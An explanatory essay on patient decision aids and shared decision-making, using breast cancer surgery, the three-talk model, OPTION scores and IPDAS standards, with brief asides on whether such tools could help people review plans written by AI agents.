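# Patient decision aids, shared decision-making, and whether they could help people review AI plans

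## What a decision aid is and which gap it addresses

A patient decision aid is a tool that states a health decision, lists the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient consider which of these matter most to them. It may be a leaflet, a video, a one-page grid or a website. By March 2022, researchers had tested such tools in 209 randomized trials covering 71 decisions, according to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. Decision aids are part of a wider practice called shared decision-making, in which the clinician and patient compare the options and choose together, using the clinician's medical knowledge and the patient's goals and priorities.

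Early breast cancer shows what a decision aid has to do. A woman with a small tumor can often choose between a lumpectomy, which removes the tumor and leaves most of the breast, and a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. Her surgeon knows several things about this choice that she probably does not, including that it should make little or no difference to how long she lives. The US breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen collects the long-term trials in *Mastectomy vs lumpectomy plus radiation and overall survival in early breast cancer*. In a trial of 1,851 women, 47% of those who had a mastectomy were alive after 21 years, compared with 46% of those who had a lumpectomy with radiotherapy. Survival was six and seven percentage points higher after mastectomy in two smaller trials, and one point higher after lumpectomy in another. None of these differences was statistically significant.

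The surgeon also knows where the options differ. The National Cancer Institute's *Choosing Between a Lumpectomy and Mastectomy*, a US government web page for patients, gives the figures. Of every 100 women who have a lumpectomy with radiotherapy, 5 to 10 get cancer in the same breast within 12 years, and after a mastectomy about 5 in 100 get it on the same side of the chest. Radiotherapy often means a session five days a week for up to six weeks. Most women return to their usual activities within two weeks of a lumpectomy, three to four weeks after a mastectomy, and six to eight weeks or longer if the surgeon also reconstructs the breast. A reconstructed breast has little feeling.

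But the surgeon cannot look up whether this woman can get to a clinic every weekday for six weeks, how much she minds losing a breast, or how much she would worry about the cancer returning. The National Cancer Institute asks readers about these things, including how they would feel about needing a mastectomy later if the cancer came back, and how important the look and feel of the breast are to them.

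The option set is the list of alternatives open to the person deciding, including doing nothing. The National Cancer Institute compares three surgical options (lumpectomy, mastectomy, and mastectomy with reconstruction) and leaves out having no operation. That omission is harmless for most women with early breast cancer, but not for all. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), an article in the medical journal BMJ, describes Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who has a mastectomy and then learns that a friend took hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer caused her problems. Susan bitterly regrets the operation. Nobody had misinformed her about mastectomy, but she had never properly considered the alternative.

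### When one option is clearly best

Breast cancer surgery is a preference-sensitive decision because it has more than one medically reasonable option and the right choice depends on what the patient values. *Preference-sensitive care*, a briefing from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, a research group that maps how Americans use health care, uses it as the model example and contrasts it with hip fracture. Someone who breaks a hip is in great pain, the diagnosis is seldom in doubt, and doctors everywhere accept surgical repair as the treatment. The briefing's table of treatments lists "No alternatives" for hip fracture. Rates of hip fracture repair reflect this agreement. They differ little between US regions, and the small differences seem to follow the number of fractures. Rates of back surgery are more than seven times as variable.

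Health researchers use the term "effective care" for treatments with high benefit and low risk. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* gives childhood immunization and aspirin for heart attacks as examples. Close to 100% of the target group should get these treatments. Because one option is clearly better, nearly everyone who compared the options would make the same choice. Patients still need an explanation and can still refuse, but the practical problem is getting the treatment to everyone who should have it.

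A decision with several options isn't necessarily preference-sensitive. In a survey for the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, which published *Making Health Care Decisions* in 1982, physicians saw the choice of antibiotic for strep throat as the doctor's decision, although several antibiotics may work. They saw amniocentesis, a test on the fluid around the fetus, as largely the patient's decision when the pregnant woman was over 35. The antibiotics differ in ways that few patients care about, while having or not having the test can matter enormously to the woman.

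The same report gives a less clear-cut case. A baseball pitcher has a persistently inflamed elbow, and his doctor points out that changing position would end the problem for good. The pitcher may prefer to keep taking cortisone. Changing position is clearly better on medical grounds, but it is the best choice only if he wants a healthy elbow more than he wants to pitch. Calling an option "clearly best" therefore always assumes something about what the person wants. With a broken hip, that assumption is safe enough not to need checking.

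### Two gaps

The expertise gap is the difference between what an adviser knows about the options and what the person who must approve one of them knows. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) measured it for breast surgery in *Measuring decision quality*. They mailed the same factual questions to women who had had early breast cancer, to the surgeons, oncologists and nurses who treat it at four US academic cancer centers, and to a small group of healthy women who worked at one of those centers. Clinicians scored 87.7% on average and patients scored 52.7%. The healthy women, who had never faced the decision, scored 49.3%, only slightly below the patients. When asked which treatment option helps women live longer, 96% of clinicians and 57% of patients correctly answered that there is no difference. The patients answered about two and a half years after choosing and had surely forgotten some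 of the facts, though Sepucha and colleagues point to similarly low scores in studies that reached patients much sooner.

A patient who scored 100% on that test could still get the wrong operation, because the right choice also depends on what she wants. Clinicians guess at this, often badly. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* cites a study in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. The article calls this error preference misdiagnosis. It is "silent" because no later test reveals it. A hospital opens an inquiry when a laboratory mixes up a biopsy, but it counts an operation as a success even if the surgeon misread the patient's priorities.

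The 7% figure looks too low to take at face value. In the survey by Sepucha and colleagues, at least 30% of patients put keeping the breast among their top three goals, so the size of the mismatch probably depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question. The finding that doctors misjudge patients' priorities seems much more reliable than any particular percentage.

Patients may also be unsure of their own priorities. Most have never had to choose between losing a breast and having six weeks of radiotherapy. In the same survey, women who cared more about keeping the breast tended to care less about removing it for peace of mind, but the correlation was only −0.46, which suggests that a fair number wanted both to some degree. Mastectomy and lumpectomy patients gave similar ratings to avoiding a recurrence (9.9 and 9.6 out of 10), so that wish has little bearing on the choice. They differed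 much more on removing the breast for peace of mind (9.3 and 3.5) and avoiding radiation (5.1 and 2.1). Some of that difference may be hindsight, since the women gave these ratings long after surgery and people often come to prefer what they chose.

A decision aid has a different part for each gap. The information part gives the facts. Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) say in *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* that it should cover how the condition is likely to develop without treatment, what each treatment involves, and the possible benefits and harms of each, with their likelihoods. The other part, values clarification, is an exercise that helps patients work out how much each feature of the options matters to them. The National Cancer Institute's list of questions is a very plain version; other aids use ratings or trade-offs. The surgeon still learns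 what matters to a patient only if the patient says so, which is a large part of the case for having a conversation as well as a leaflet.

Which facts a decision aid should include depends on what the person cares about, so the facts can't simply come first and the wishes second. Most theories of decision-making do use that order, as Feldman-Stewart and colleagues explain, with a person building up relevant knowledge and then forming preferences from it. But among men with early prostate cancer who worry about "the cancer spreading", some want to know the chance that it will spread, while others want to know where it would go, because they dread a tumor in the brain more than one elsewhere. An aid that gives only the percentage doesn't answer the second group's question. Patients' information needs often differ from their clinicians' priorities and from each other's, so writing even the factual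 part takes more than expert knowledge of the disease.

Trials test whether decision aids work by comparing them with usual care. In Cochrane's review, usual care means general information, a risk assessment, a guideline summary, a placebo intervention such as material on another topic, or no intervention. It is easier for a decision aid to improve on no intervention than on a good leaflet. With that caveat, people who used decision aids knew more than those who had usual care, and they were probably more likely to choose in line with what mattered to them.

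### Where the ideas came from

Much of the early evidence that doctors' preferences were replacing patients' came from comparing medical care across small areas. John Wennberg, a physician with training in epidemiology who ran a federal health program in northern New England, divided Vermont into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents used most. Bronner and Goodman (2022) recount in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* that he found large differences between areas in surgery, hospital admissions and spending, and that differences in need did not appear to explain them. He and Alan Gittelsohn published the results in *Science* as *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973). Wennberg's group later worked with doctors in Maine on operations for enlarged prostates, and found that some operated early to prevent trouble later, while others operated only to relieve symptoms.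 A town's operation rate could therefore depend on which of these theories its doctors held.

Breast surgery followed the same pattern. In 1992–93, 48% of Medicare patients (mostly Americans aged 65 and over) with early breast cancer in Elyria, Ohio, had breast-sparing surgery, compared with 23% in Cleveland and under 12% in Columbus. The Dartmouth Atlas Project calls it "inherently unlikely" that the women's preferences differed this much between cities, but it bases this on plausibility, not on a survey of the women. There is better evidence from Rapid City, South Dakota, where the rate was about 1%. A reporter found that the surgeon who did nearly all the operations there favored mastectomy and did not offer lumpectomy. An older British case provides clearer evidence. In the 1930s, the pediatrician J. Alison Glover studied a school district where the rate of tonsillectomies fell by a factor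 of ten within a year of a new health officer taking over.

The President's Commission came to the problem from law and ethics. Congress had asked it to study informed consent, and it concluded that valid consent is a process of "shared decisionmaking" rather than the routine signing of a form. It rejected both paternalism, in which the doctor decides, and what it called patient sovereignty, in which the doctor only carries out orders. The professional has expert knowledge of the diagnosis and treatments, and the patient is better placed to judge what these would mean for his or her own goals. In practice, researchers who observed hospital staff for the Commission found that staff almost never presented alternatives, and that patients mostly wanted to know what treatment was coming and why. In the Commission's survey, 72% of the public said they would prefer to decide jointly with their doctor,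 while 88% of physicians believed that patients wanted the doctor to choose.

Two features of the Commission's position matter beyond medicine. In its account, patients choose among the options that professionals consider medically acceptable, plus no further treatment, so professionals keep a good deal of power by deciding what goes on the list. The Commission also argued that people would still have a claim to make such decisions for themselves even if "an expert (or a computer) could do the job better".

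Neither Wennberg nor the Commission had said exactly what counts as sharing a decision. In *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) criticized the concept as loosely defined and proposed four requirements: at least the physician and patient take part; both share information; both take steps to build agreement on the preferred treatment; and they agree on the treatment to carry out. By these requirements, a woman who reads a decision aid at home and announces her choice has not shared the decision, and a surgeon and patient can share one without any tool. Charles and her colleagues were writing about life-threatening illness with several treatments, different possible outcomes and substantial uncertainty.

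### From treatments to plans

People now face another kind of expertise gap. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. Some agents write out a plan and wait for approval before acting. Plan review is the person's check of that plan. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to move her online store to a new payment provider and gets back a forty-step plan that affects refunds, tax records and customer accounts. She may not understand many of the steps, and the agent may be unable to infer from her request that she would rather lose a day's sales than a single customer's order history.

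The shopkeeper faces both of the gaps found in the surgeon's office, but much of what makes a decision aid possible is missing. The woman with breast cancer has two or three options, and researchers have followed patients who took them for twenty years. The shopkeeper has a single, untested plan that was written for her that morning. Can a tool built for choosing among a few well-studied treatments help someone approve a long plan written by a system with more knowledge than they have?

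## How shared decision-making works, step by step

In 1997, Charles and her colleagues proposed four requirements that define a shared decision, but a surgeon who reads them still won't know how to begin the conversation. *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) divides the conversation into team talk, option talk and decision talk, in that order, and gives a line of script for each. The example that follows uses an invented patient.

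### One patient, three kinds of talk

Joan is 58, runs a bakery on her own and has just learned that she has early breast cancer. She arrives wanting a mastectomy because she assumes that removing the whole breast will give her a better chance of living.

In team talk, before describing the operations, the surgeon has to tell Joan that there is a choice, offer support in making it, and ask about her goals. Elwyn and colleagues suggest the words "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best." Joan says that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and that she can't close the bakery for long because nobody else can run it.

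In option talk, Joan and her surgeon use a decision aid to compare the alternatives. The surgeon shows her a one-page grid with the National Cancer Institute's figures on recurrence, recovery and radiotherapy. Women live about as long after either operation, so Joan's reason for wanting a mastectomy no longer holds. With a lumpectomy she would return to work sooner, but she would need weeks of radiotherapy and have a slightly higher chance of the cancer returning in the breast.

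Decision talk opens with another scripted line, "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision." Joan realizes that she could fit radiotherapy into the afternoons, after the shop shuts, while closing for a month might put her out of business. But the thought of the cancer coming back frightens her more than she expected, and she wants to talk to her sister. At a second visit she asks whether the clinic can promise afternoon appointments, and the two of them briefly compare the options again before she chooses the lumpectomy. Another woman with the same grid might have kept to the mastectomy, and that choice could have been equally right for her.

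Elwyn and colleagues expect detours like this. They number the three talks in their diagram but arrange them in a loop, and they note that patients often need more than one visit. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) describes the underlying process as a move from initial to informed preferences. Joan's initial preference rested on a mistake about survival. If the surgeon had asked Joan what she wanted as soon as she sat down, Joan would have had a mastectomy, and the notes would have shown that the surgeon respected her wishes.

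### From "choice talk" to "team talk"

The 2012 version of the model began with choice talk, in which the clinician made sure the patient knew reasonable options existed. Team talk later replaced this step. Users had found the name "choice talk" too close to "option talk". They also complained that the model had no place for goals or for explaining risk, and paid too little attention to patients' preferences and circumstances. Another reason for the change was research describing how illness brings a loss of power as well as uncertainty. Most patients have never faced the decision before, and some take "it's your choice" to mean the doctor is leaving them to decide alone. In team talk, the clinician tells patients they have a choice and offers to help them make it.

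One expert complained that a draft of the revised model had lost "the essential point, often unrecognized, that there is a decision to be made". Elwyn and colleagues restored it by making the first task of team talk to tell patients that choices exist. Others doubted that patients see themselves as part of a team of health professionals, but Elwyn and colleagues kept the name "team talk".

The revision took three rounds of consultation. In the first, 19 of 30 invited experts commented on a draft. Eleven had clinical qualifications and eight were researchers. All 19 also co-authored the article, so they were not independent reviewers. The second was an online survey sent to mailing lists for people interested in the subject. It received 153 complete responses, seven of them from patients, and about nine in ten respondents had at least a master's degree. In the third, 316 of 1,470 invited doctors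 in the US and UK replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the model was easy to understand and 59% that it could help in practice, while 54% thought that doctors would need training to use it. When asked how the model should be drawn, 158 doctors preferred a loop, 120 preferred a straight line, and 38 had no preference.

Most of the doctors who replied find the model clear, and people who study shared decision-making mostly like it. We can't tell from these numbers whether it leads to better decisions, because nobody recorded a consultation or compared patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't. Elwyn and colleagues concede that patients had limited input and explain that clinicians are the intended users, but this is still an awkward gap in a model about sharing decisions with patients.

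Later interviews fill a little of this gap. In *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, patients who helped develop a course for cancer doctors thought the three talks would make a doctor less likely to forget something important, such as the alternatives, but might disturb the flow of the conversation. Clinicians in *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* liked the model too, but said they didn't separate option talk from decision talk.

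The model also fits badly when nobody yet knows what the decision is. *Beyond involvement* describes Phil, whose problem seems to be high blood sugar until he and his doctor talk and find a different one. Ideas about what to do emerge only as they come to understand his situation, so nobody could have prepared a grid for him like the one a surgeon can show Joan.

### Goals before options

More than one model of shared decision-making left out goal setting. In 2006 Gregory Makoul and Marla Clayman reviewed the published definitions and combined the most common elements. These included explaining the problem, presenting the options with their pros and cons, exploring the patient's values, giving the doctor's recommendation, and either making the decision or openly postponing it, but not setting goals. *Goal setting is insufficiently recognised as an essential part of shared decision-making*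 reports interviews with clinicians who treat older patients with several illnesses. Sixteen of them, about half, brought up setting goals.

Suppose a man of 82 has heart failure, diabetes and bad knees. He takes a water tablet that eases his breathing but keeps him near a toilet all morning, and he most wants to get to his allotment. If his doctor starts with options, she has to consider every treatment for every condition. If she starts with his wish to get to the allotment, the first decision is probably when, or whether, he takes the tablet.

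*Goal-Based Shared Decision-Making* (Elwyn and Vermunt, 2019) builds this order into the three talks, using the three levels of goal developed in *A three‐goal model for patients with multimorbidity* (Vermunt, Harmsen and colleagues, 2017). The top level is what the person wants from life, the second is the daily activities they want to manage, and the third is goals for a particular disease or symptom. The clinician and patient rank the goals on a chart called a Goal Board and match treatments to them. Elwyn and Vermunt work through the method with one patient who has several long-term conditions, and say that others still need to evaluate it.

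Following through on patients' goals seems to be harder than asking about them. In interviews for *Building an understanding of goal oriented care through the experiences of people*, fifty people with chronic conditions recognized being asked about their goals, but had less experience of setting them with a professional or checking later whether they had met them.

*Shared decision‐making for older adults with cardiovascular disease* describes a proposal by the physician Muriel Gillick that goes further. Because doctors so rarely follow the standard model, she proposes that patients state their goals and doctors choose the treatment that fits them. Patients would have much less to do. But goals often conflict, and someone has to settle the conflict. Joan wanted to live as long as possible and keep her bakery open. A surgeon who knew only that could have defended either operation. The surgeon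 also needed to know how Joan felt about a recurrence risk a few percentage points higher, and Joan herself found that out only when she saw the figures.

### Facts from the doctor, values from the patient

Elwyn and colleagues argue that shared decision-making, done well, combines the clinician's expertise in medicine with the patient's expertise in their own life and priorities. Each has knowledge the other lacks, so both have a reason to take part. Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, call the strict version of this idea a "fact-value division of labor". The philosopher Dan Brock had helped formulate that version, but in *The ideal of shared decision making between physicians and patients* (1993) he calls it too simple as an ideal, though a reasonable rough guide to practice.

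One difficulty is that medical facts already contain value judgments. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, points out that researchers running a trial must decide whom to recruit, what to measure and how much risk of error to accept. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That cutoff reflects a view about whether it is worse to report a false effect or miss a real one.

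The survival row in Joan's grid contains a judgment like this. It shows no difference, although the results of two smaller trials leaned toward mastectomy. Treating those results as chance is sound, since the largest trial found almost no difference. But a woman who would give up nearly anything for a slim chance of a longer life might want to know about them, and nothing in the grid would prompt her to ask.

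Doctors also apply their own values when they choose which facts to mention. Brown cites the British case of *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), in which an obstetrician did not warn Mrs Montgomery about shoulder dystocia, where the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The obstetrician said the warning would probably have made her patient prefer a caesarean, which she thought was not in the patient's interest. The shoulder got stuck, the baby was left with cerebral palsy, and the case changed British law on what doctors must disclose. Patients also can't count on doctors to have the facts right. In studies that Brown cites, 28% to 40% of doctors got at least one of three simple number questions wrong, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000.

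A strict division of labor also rests on a shaky assumption about patients, that they already know what they value and lack only information. Emanuel and Emanuel think that people's values are often half-formed and in conflict. They give the example of a recently divorced 43-year-old woman with breast cancer and a new job. A paternalistic doctor tells her to have radiotherapy and chemotherapy. An "informative" doctor gives her the survival figures and waits for her to decide. An "interpretive" doctor listens, suggests that she wants to fight the cancer without giving up months of her new life, and concludes that radiotherapy fits this but chemotherapy doesn't. A "deliberative" doctor says that she should have radiotherapy and join a trial of chemotherapy, partly for the sake of future patients. The three doctors who make recommendations each recommend something different, though the medical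 evidence is the same.

People who accept all this draw opposite conclusions about the doctor's role. The physician Robert McNutt argues that only the patient can know whether a benefit is worth its harms, so doctor and patient can share information but never a decision. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* describes the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that doctors should say what they believe is best and argue for it without pressuring the patient. Doctors have seen how illness affects people's lives, and patients may find it a burden to weigh everything alone.

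Savulescu has the stronger argument. Doctors' values enter the conversation whether or not anyone asks for them, and a patient can argue only with the ones she hears. McNutt is right that Joan makes the final decision, but the surgeon still does more than deliver facts. Brown's objection applies more to a leaflet than to a conversation, because Joan can ask her surgeon why the grid shows no difference in survival, and the surgeon can bring up the smaller trials. The objection also gives clinicians a reason to be open about where the judgments lie. None of this justifies going back to letting the doctor decide alone, since doctors who can't keep their values out of the facts are poorly placed to choose for someone else.

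### What happens in real consultations

To find out how often clinicians do any of this, researchers record consultations and score them from 0 to 100 on the OPTION scale, which has twelve-item and five-item versions. *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide* describes the five-item version, in which observers give up to four points each for making clear that options exist, helping the patient become informed, explaining risks and benefits, drawing out preferences, and using those preferences in the decision.

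Family doctors score low on involving patients in decisions. In *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making*, Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 studies and found a median score of 16 out of 100 before any training or decision aid, which is about three points out of 20 on the five-item version. Scores have not improved over time, averaging 21.7 in studies published before 2012 and 18.7 in those from 2013 on.

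Some of this may be unfair to the doctors. Many decisions in family practice are small, and a doctor who has known a patient for twenty years may not need to ask what that patient cares about. Observers can also differ in how strictly they score, though in the recent trial *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, two trained raters agreed closely after ten recordings.

Even so, higher stakes don't reliably produce the full conversation. *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* (2025) reports a mean of 40 for consultations about cancer of the gullet, with a range from 18 to 67. Clinicians mostly brought patients into the decision halfway through the consultation or near the end, although the three-talk model puts this step first. None of the consultations included a discussion of how much the patient wanted to be involved.

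Training and tools seem to help, but it's hard to say how much. Ubbink and colleagues pooled seven studies and found a gain of about 12 points. Cochrane's *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care* covers 87 studies up to June 2017, with 45,641 patients across all kinds of health care. It rates nearly all the evidence as low or very low certainty and doesn't conclude that any approach works.

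In the Cochrane figures, though, outside observers saw much larger gains in shared decision-making than patients reported. When researchers trained clinicians and also gave patients something such as a decision aid, observers' ratings were 1.10 standard deviations higher than with usual care. Patients reported a rise of only 0.13, which could easily be chance. With activities for clinicians alone, such as training, observers saw a rise of 0.70 and patients reported 0.03. The observers' and patients' ratings came from different studies, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is what one would expect if clinicians learned to say the right lines and patients didn't feel any more involved.

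Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays for a first lung cancer screening scan only after a documented visit in which a clinician and patient share the decision using at least one decision aid. According to *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, the visit must also cover smoking, the patient's other illnesses, and willingness to have follow-up treatment. Medicare requires the visit because screening has both benefits and risks. Low-dose CT scans of current and former heavy smokers cut deaths from lung cancer by about 20%, but false alarms can lead to unnecessary invasive procedures.

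*Evaluating Shared Decision Making for Lung Cancer Screening* (Brenner, Malo and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 14 recorded conversations about starting screening, drawn from a large database. The average OPTION score was 6 out of 100, and the highest was 17. The visits averaged 13 minutes, with 59 seconds spent discussing screening. Every physician recommended screening, almost none mentioned harms, and there was no sign of a decision aid, although half the patients had Medicare.

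Fourteen conversations is a very small sample. The recordings also begin in April 2014, before the 2015 Medicare rule, so the rule may not yet have applied to some of the doctors. Still, given the 59 seconds found here, it would be surprising if a larger sample showed doctors carefully comparing the options.

Such a rule could easily become a formality. Medicare can check that a visit took place and that someone noted a decision aid in the record, but it can't easily check whether the patient was informed, whether the choice fit her goals, or whether the conversation was good. Those are the three criteria for a good screening decision in *Development and psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument* (2026). A busy doctor who already thinks the scan is a good idea can meet the requirement by writing a sentence and ticking a box, much as someone who approves one AI agent's request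 after another may stop reading them. The patient may then be worse off than under an openly paternalistic doctor, because the record now shows the choice as hers.

Daniel Reuland, who co-wrote the lung screening study, told Imaging Technology News (2018) that guidelines and payment rules are not enough, and suggested that support staff use decision aids to do more of the patient education. That would help with the shortage of time, but it would do less about the doctors in the recordings, who all recommended the scan and hardly mentioned a reason to refuse it.

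## Who writes a decision aid and how its content is checked

If support staff gave everyone a decision aid before a first lung scan, as Reuland suggests, patients would read about false alarms even if the doctor never mentioned them. But that works only if the aid's writers included false alarms and got the numbers right, and patients can't check that. Joan's grid put the chance of cancer returning in the same breast at 5 to 10 in 100 after a lumpectomy, and she couldn't have told whether the real figure was 2 or 20. She was trusting the researchers who ran the trials and whoever copied their results into the grid.

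### From a topic to a finished aid

*A systematic development process for patient decision aids* (Coulter, Stilwell and colleagues, 2013) sets out the steps for developing a decision aid. Developers find out what patients and clinicians need, gather the evidence, write a prototype, and then test it in two rounds, called alpha and beta testing.

*The Development and Testing of a Patient Decision Aid* describes how one team developed an aid for people with ovarian cancer who were considering niraparib, a drug that aims to keep the cancer from coming back after chemotherapy. The team first decided which patients the aid was for and which treatment options it would cover. It then set up a steering committee, reviewed the literature, filled in a standard template and had patients and physicians try the result. A few people therefore chose the options at the start. The literature review could still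 change them, but a patient reading the aid won't see which options were left out.

Choosing which outcomes to include takes more consultation. *Development of an online patient decision aid for kidney failure treatment* describes surveys and focus groups in which the developers presented patients with 15 outcomes taken from two international lists. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues point out that focus groups and interviews, which developers often rely on, show what people want to know, but that developers need a survey to find out how many people want to know it. The law on consent has also moved toward the patient's view of what matters. The first legal standard was what doctors agreed patients should hear, the second was what a reasonable person would need to know, and the third is what the individual patient considers important. The writers of a leaflet can aim to meet the reasonable-person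 standard, but someone has to talk to Joan to learn that she needs to know about afternoon appointments.

The facts in a decision aid mostly come from trials that other people ran years earlier. The developers find those trials, judge how good they are and summarize the results in a few numbers, ideally starting from a systematic review or a clinical guideline. If nobody has measured an outcome, the developers have no number to give, however carefully they test the wording.

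Testing with users mainly improves the wording. In *Development and acceptability of a patient decision aid*, researchers interviewed 19 patients and 13 health professionals about an aid for cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck presses on the spinal cord. The text was at nearly a twelfth-grade reading level, or grade 8.7 excluding unavoidable medical terms. International standards for decision aids recommend grade 8 or lower. Interviews like these are much more likely to catch a confusing paragraph than a wrong percentage, because the patients don't know the right one.

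New trials keep changing the numbers, so developers also have to update their aids. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids* (Vromans, Tenfelde and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 21 aids for early breast cancer. Developers had updated 13 of them in 2017 or 2018, but two dated from August 2008.

### The IPDAS criteria

Volunteers founded IPDAS, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, in 2003 out of concern about bias in decision aids. According to Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, evidence was emerging by then that the aids change what people choose. Fewer women had hysterectomies, and fewer people had surgery for a herniated disc, when they knew about nonsurgical treatments. Researchers approved of this as long as the aids were unbiased, but there was no agreed standard to stop anyone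 from publishing a biased one, so IPDAS set out to write one. The Norwegian health department now uses the IPDAS criteria to review aids for its national website.

Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) published the current version of the standards in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*. In a two-step process, 202 people from 26 countries voted on proposed changes. Each change needed 66% support in every one of four groups (policy makers, patients, health professionals and researchers), so the researchers could not outvote the patients. A criterion counted as essential only if 66% agreed that it reduces the risk of harmful bias.

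| Qualifying criteria: a tool must meet all seven to count as a decision aid | Essential criteria: an aid must meet all seven to reduce the risk of harmful bias |
|---|---|
| Describes the health condition | Rests on the best available evidence, where possible from patients and clinicians like those who will use it (new) |
| States the decision explicitly | Describes how potential users helped to design or refine it (new) |
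| Identifies the target audience (new) | Shows the good and bad features of the options in a balanced way |
| Lists the options, including waiting or doing nothing where relevant | Reports clearly where the development money came from |
| Describes the benefits of the options | Gives full citations for its evidence |
| Describes the harms of the options | Gives a production or publication date |
| Asks patients which benefits and harms matter most to them, or describes what living with the consequences is like | Gives its update policy |

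Aids for screening decisions have three additional essential criteria. They must describe what the test is supposed to measure, the consequences of finding something that would never have caused trouble, and the possible next steps after a positive or negative result.

IPDAS 5.0 also has a long list of enhancing criteria, which are desirable but optional. Describing the uncertainty around the probabilities, for example by giving a range, used to be an essential criterion, but Stacey and colleagues moved it to this list. The probabilities are optional too, and aids are expected to include them only "if reliable estimates are available". An aid with no numbers can therefore meet all fourteen criteria in the table. Five of the 21 breast cancer aids gave no probabilities.

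Leaving out numbers makes sense when nobody has good ones, since an invented figure would be worse than none. The demotion of uncertainty is harder to defend, and the policy brief gives no reason for it. A risk of 5 in 100 looks the same whether it comes from one small trial or from twenty thousand patients, unless the writers add a range. Voters also rejected a proposal to require an expiry date. Developers must state how they plan to update an aid, but an old aid with a stated plan still meets the criterion.

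### How real aids score

Many published aids don't meet these criteria. Durand, Witt and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions*, had trained raters score 30 aids from Cochrane's 2009 review. Twenty-five met all the qualifying criteria, but only three met the proposed certification criteria, as the essential criteria were then called. Most of the others failed because they lacked details that would be simple to add, such as the update policy or the funding source. The raters' average scores also differed considerably, so a borderline aid might pass with one rater and fail with another.

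Vromans and colleagues used a longer IPDAS checklist of 36 items. The breast cancer aids met 64% of the items on average, ranging from 31% to 92%. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* (2026) found only five aids for high blood pressure, and information on how they were developed was often missing. Researchers had tested one of the five in a randomized trial.

The best recent scores come from *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (Lewis, Goge and colleagues, 2026). The 51 free online aids it identified met 5.8 of the seven essential criteria on average, with scores ranging from one to seven. Some of the apparent improvement since 2015 comes from the choice of sample, because the study included only aids from the previous ten years that already met every qualifying criterion.

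It's also unclear how much a high score means. *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids* (2014), which proposed the certification criteria, includes the warning that they rate an aid's development process and design but not its clinical content, so someone still has to appraise the evidence separately. If a typist had swapped two figures in Joan's grid, it would have scored the same on citations, date, funding and layout. IPDAS 5.0 partly addresses this with its new criterion on the best available evidence, but a rater can't judge that criterion from a reference list. The rater has to open the trials, compare the numbers, and know the field well enough to notice if a better trial is missing.

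### Certification in Washington State

Washington is the only US state that certifies decision aids, partly for legal reasons. According to the Washington State Health Care Authority, under a 2007 law a patient is presumed to have given informed consent if the clinician shared the decision with them using a certified aid. To overturn that presumption, the patient needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil claims usually require.

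In the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process*, a developer submits the aid with supporting documents and $3,000, a fee that the state waives for aids that are free to the public. The Authority's medical director, or a deputy, checks that the application is complete and may ask an outside center to review the evidence. An advisory panel then reviews all the material. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Patient Decision Aids* (2021), the panel may include clinicians, lawyers, patient representatives and experts in health literacy, and its members must declare conflicts of interest. The medical director makes the final decision, which nobody can appeal.

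Certification lasts five years. Developers must report any new information that might change the content, and the state can suspend or withdraw a certificate without waiting for a report. The process covers much of what the IPDAS criteria leave out, because someone other than the author may look at the evidence. But the outside review happens only if the medical director thinks it appropriate. The Authority also forbids developers to suggest that a certificate means an aid is high quality, although its own fact sheet describes a power to certify "high-quality" aids.

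Few aids have been certified. In mid-2025 the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aids (PDAs)* listed 31, including 24 under end-of-life care. One of the others was meant to help treatment providers talk to clients about opioid use. None covered breast cancer surgery, so Joan's surgeon would have found nothing there to give her. If a certified aid contained a serious mistake, the presumption of consent would protect the clinician and make it harder for the misinformed patient to win in court.

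### How an author can steer a choice

The simplest way to steer a choice is to leave out information. Susan, the 78-year-old with heart failure, would probably have had a different treatment if someone had told her hormone therapy was an option. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, explain why readers rarely make up for an omission. Weighing every consequence of every option is hard, so people take shortcuts, such as ignoring whatever is missing. They may then think too well or too badly of a treatment without noticing why. A person reading an AI agent's report can miss an unmentioned problem in the same way.

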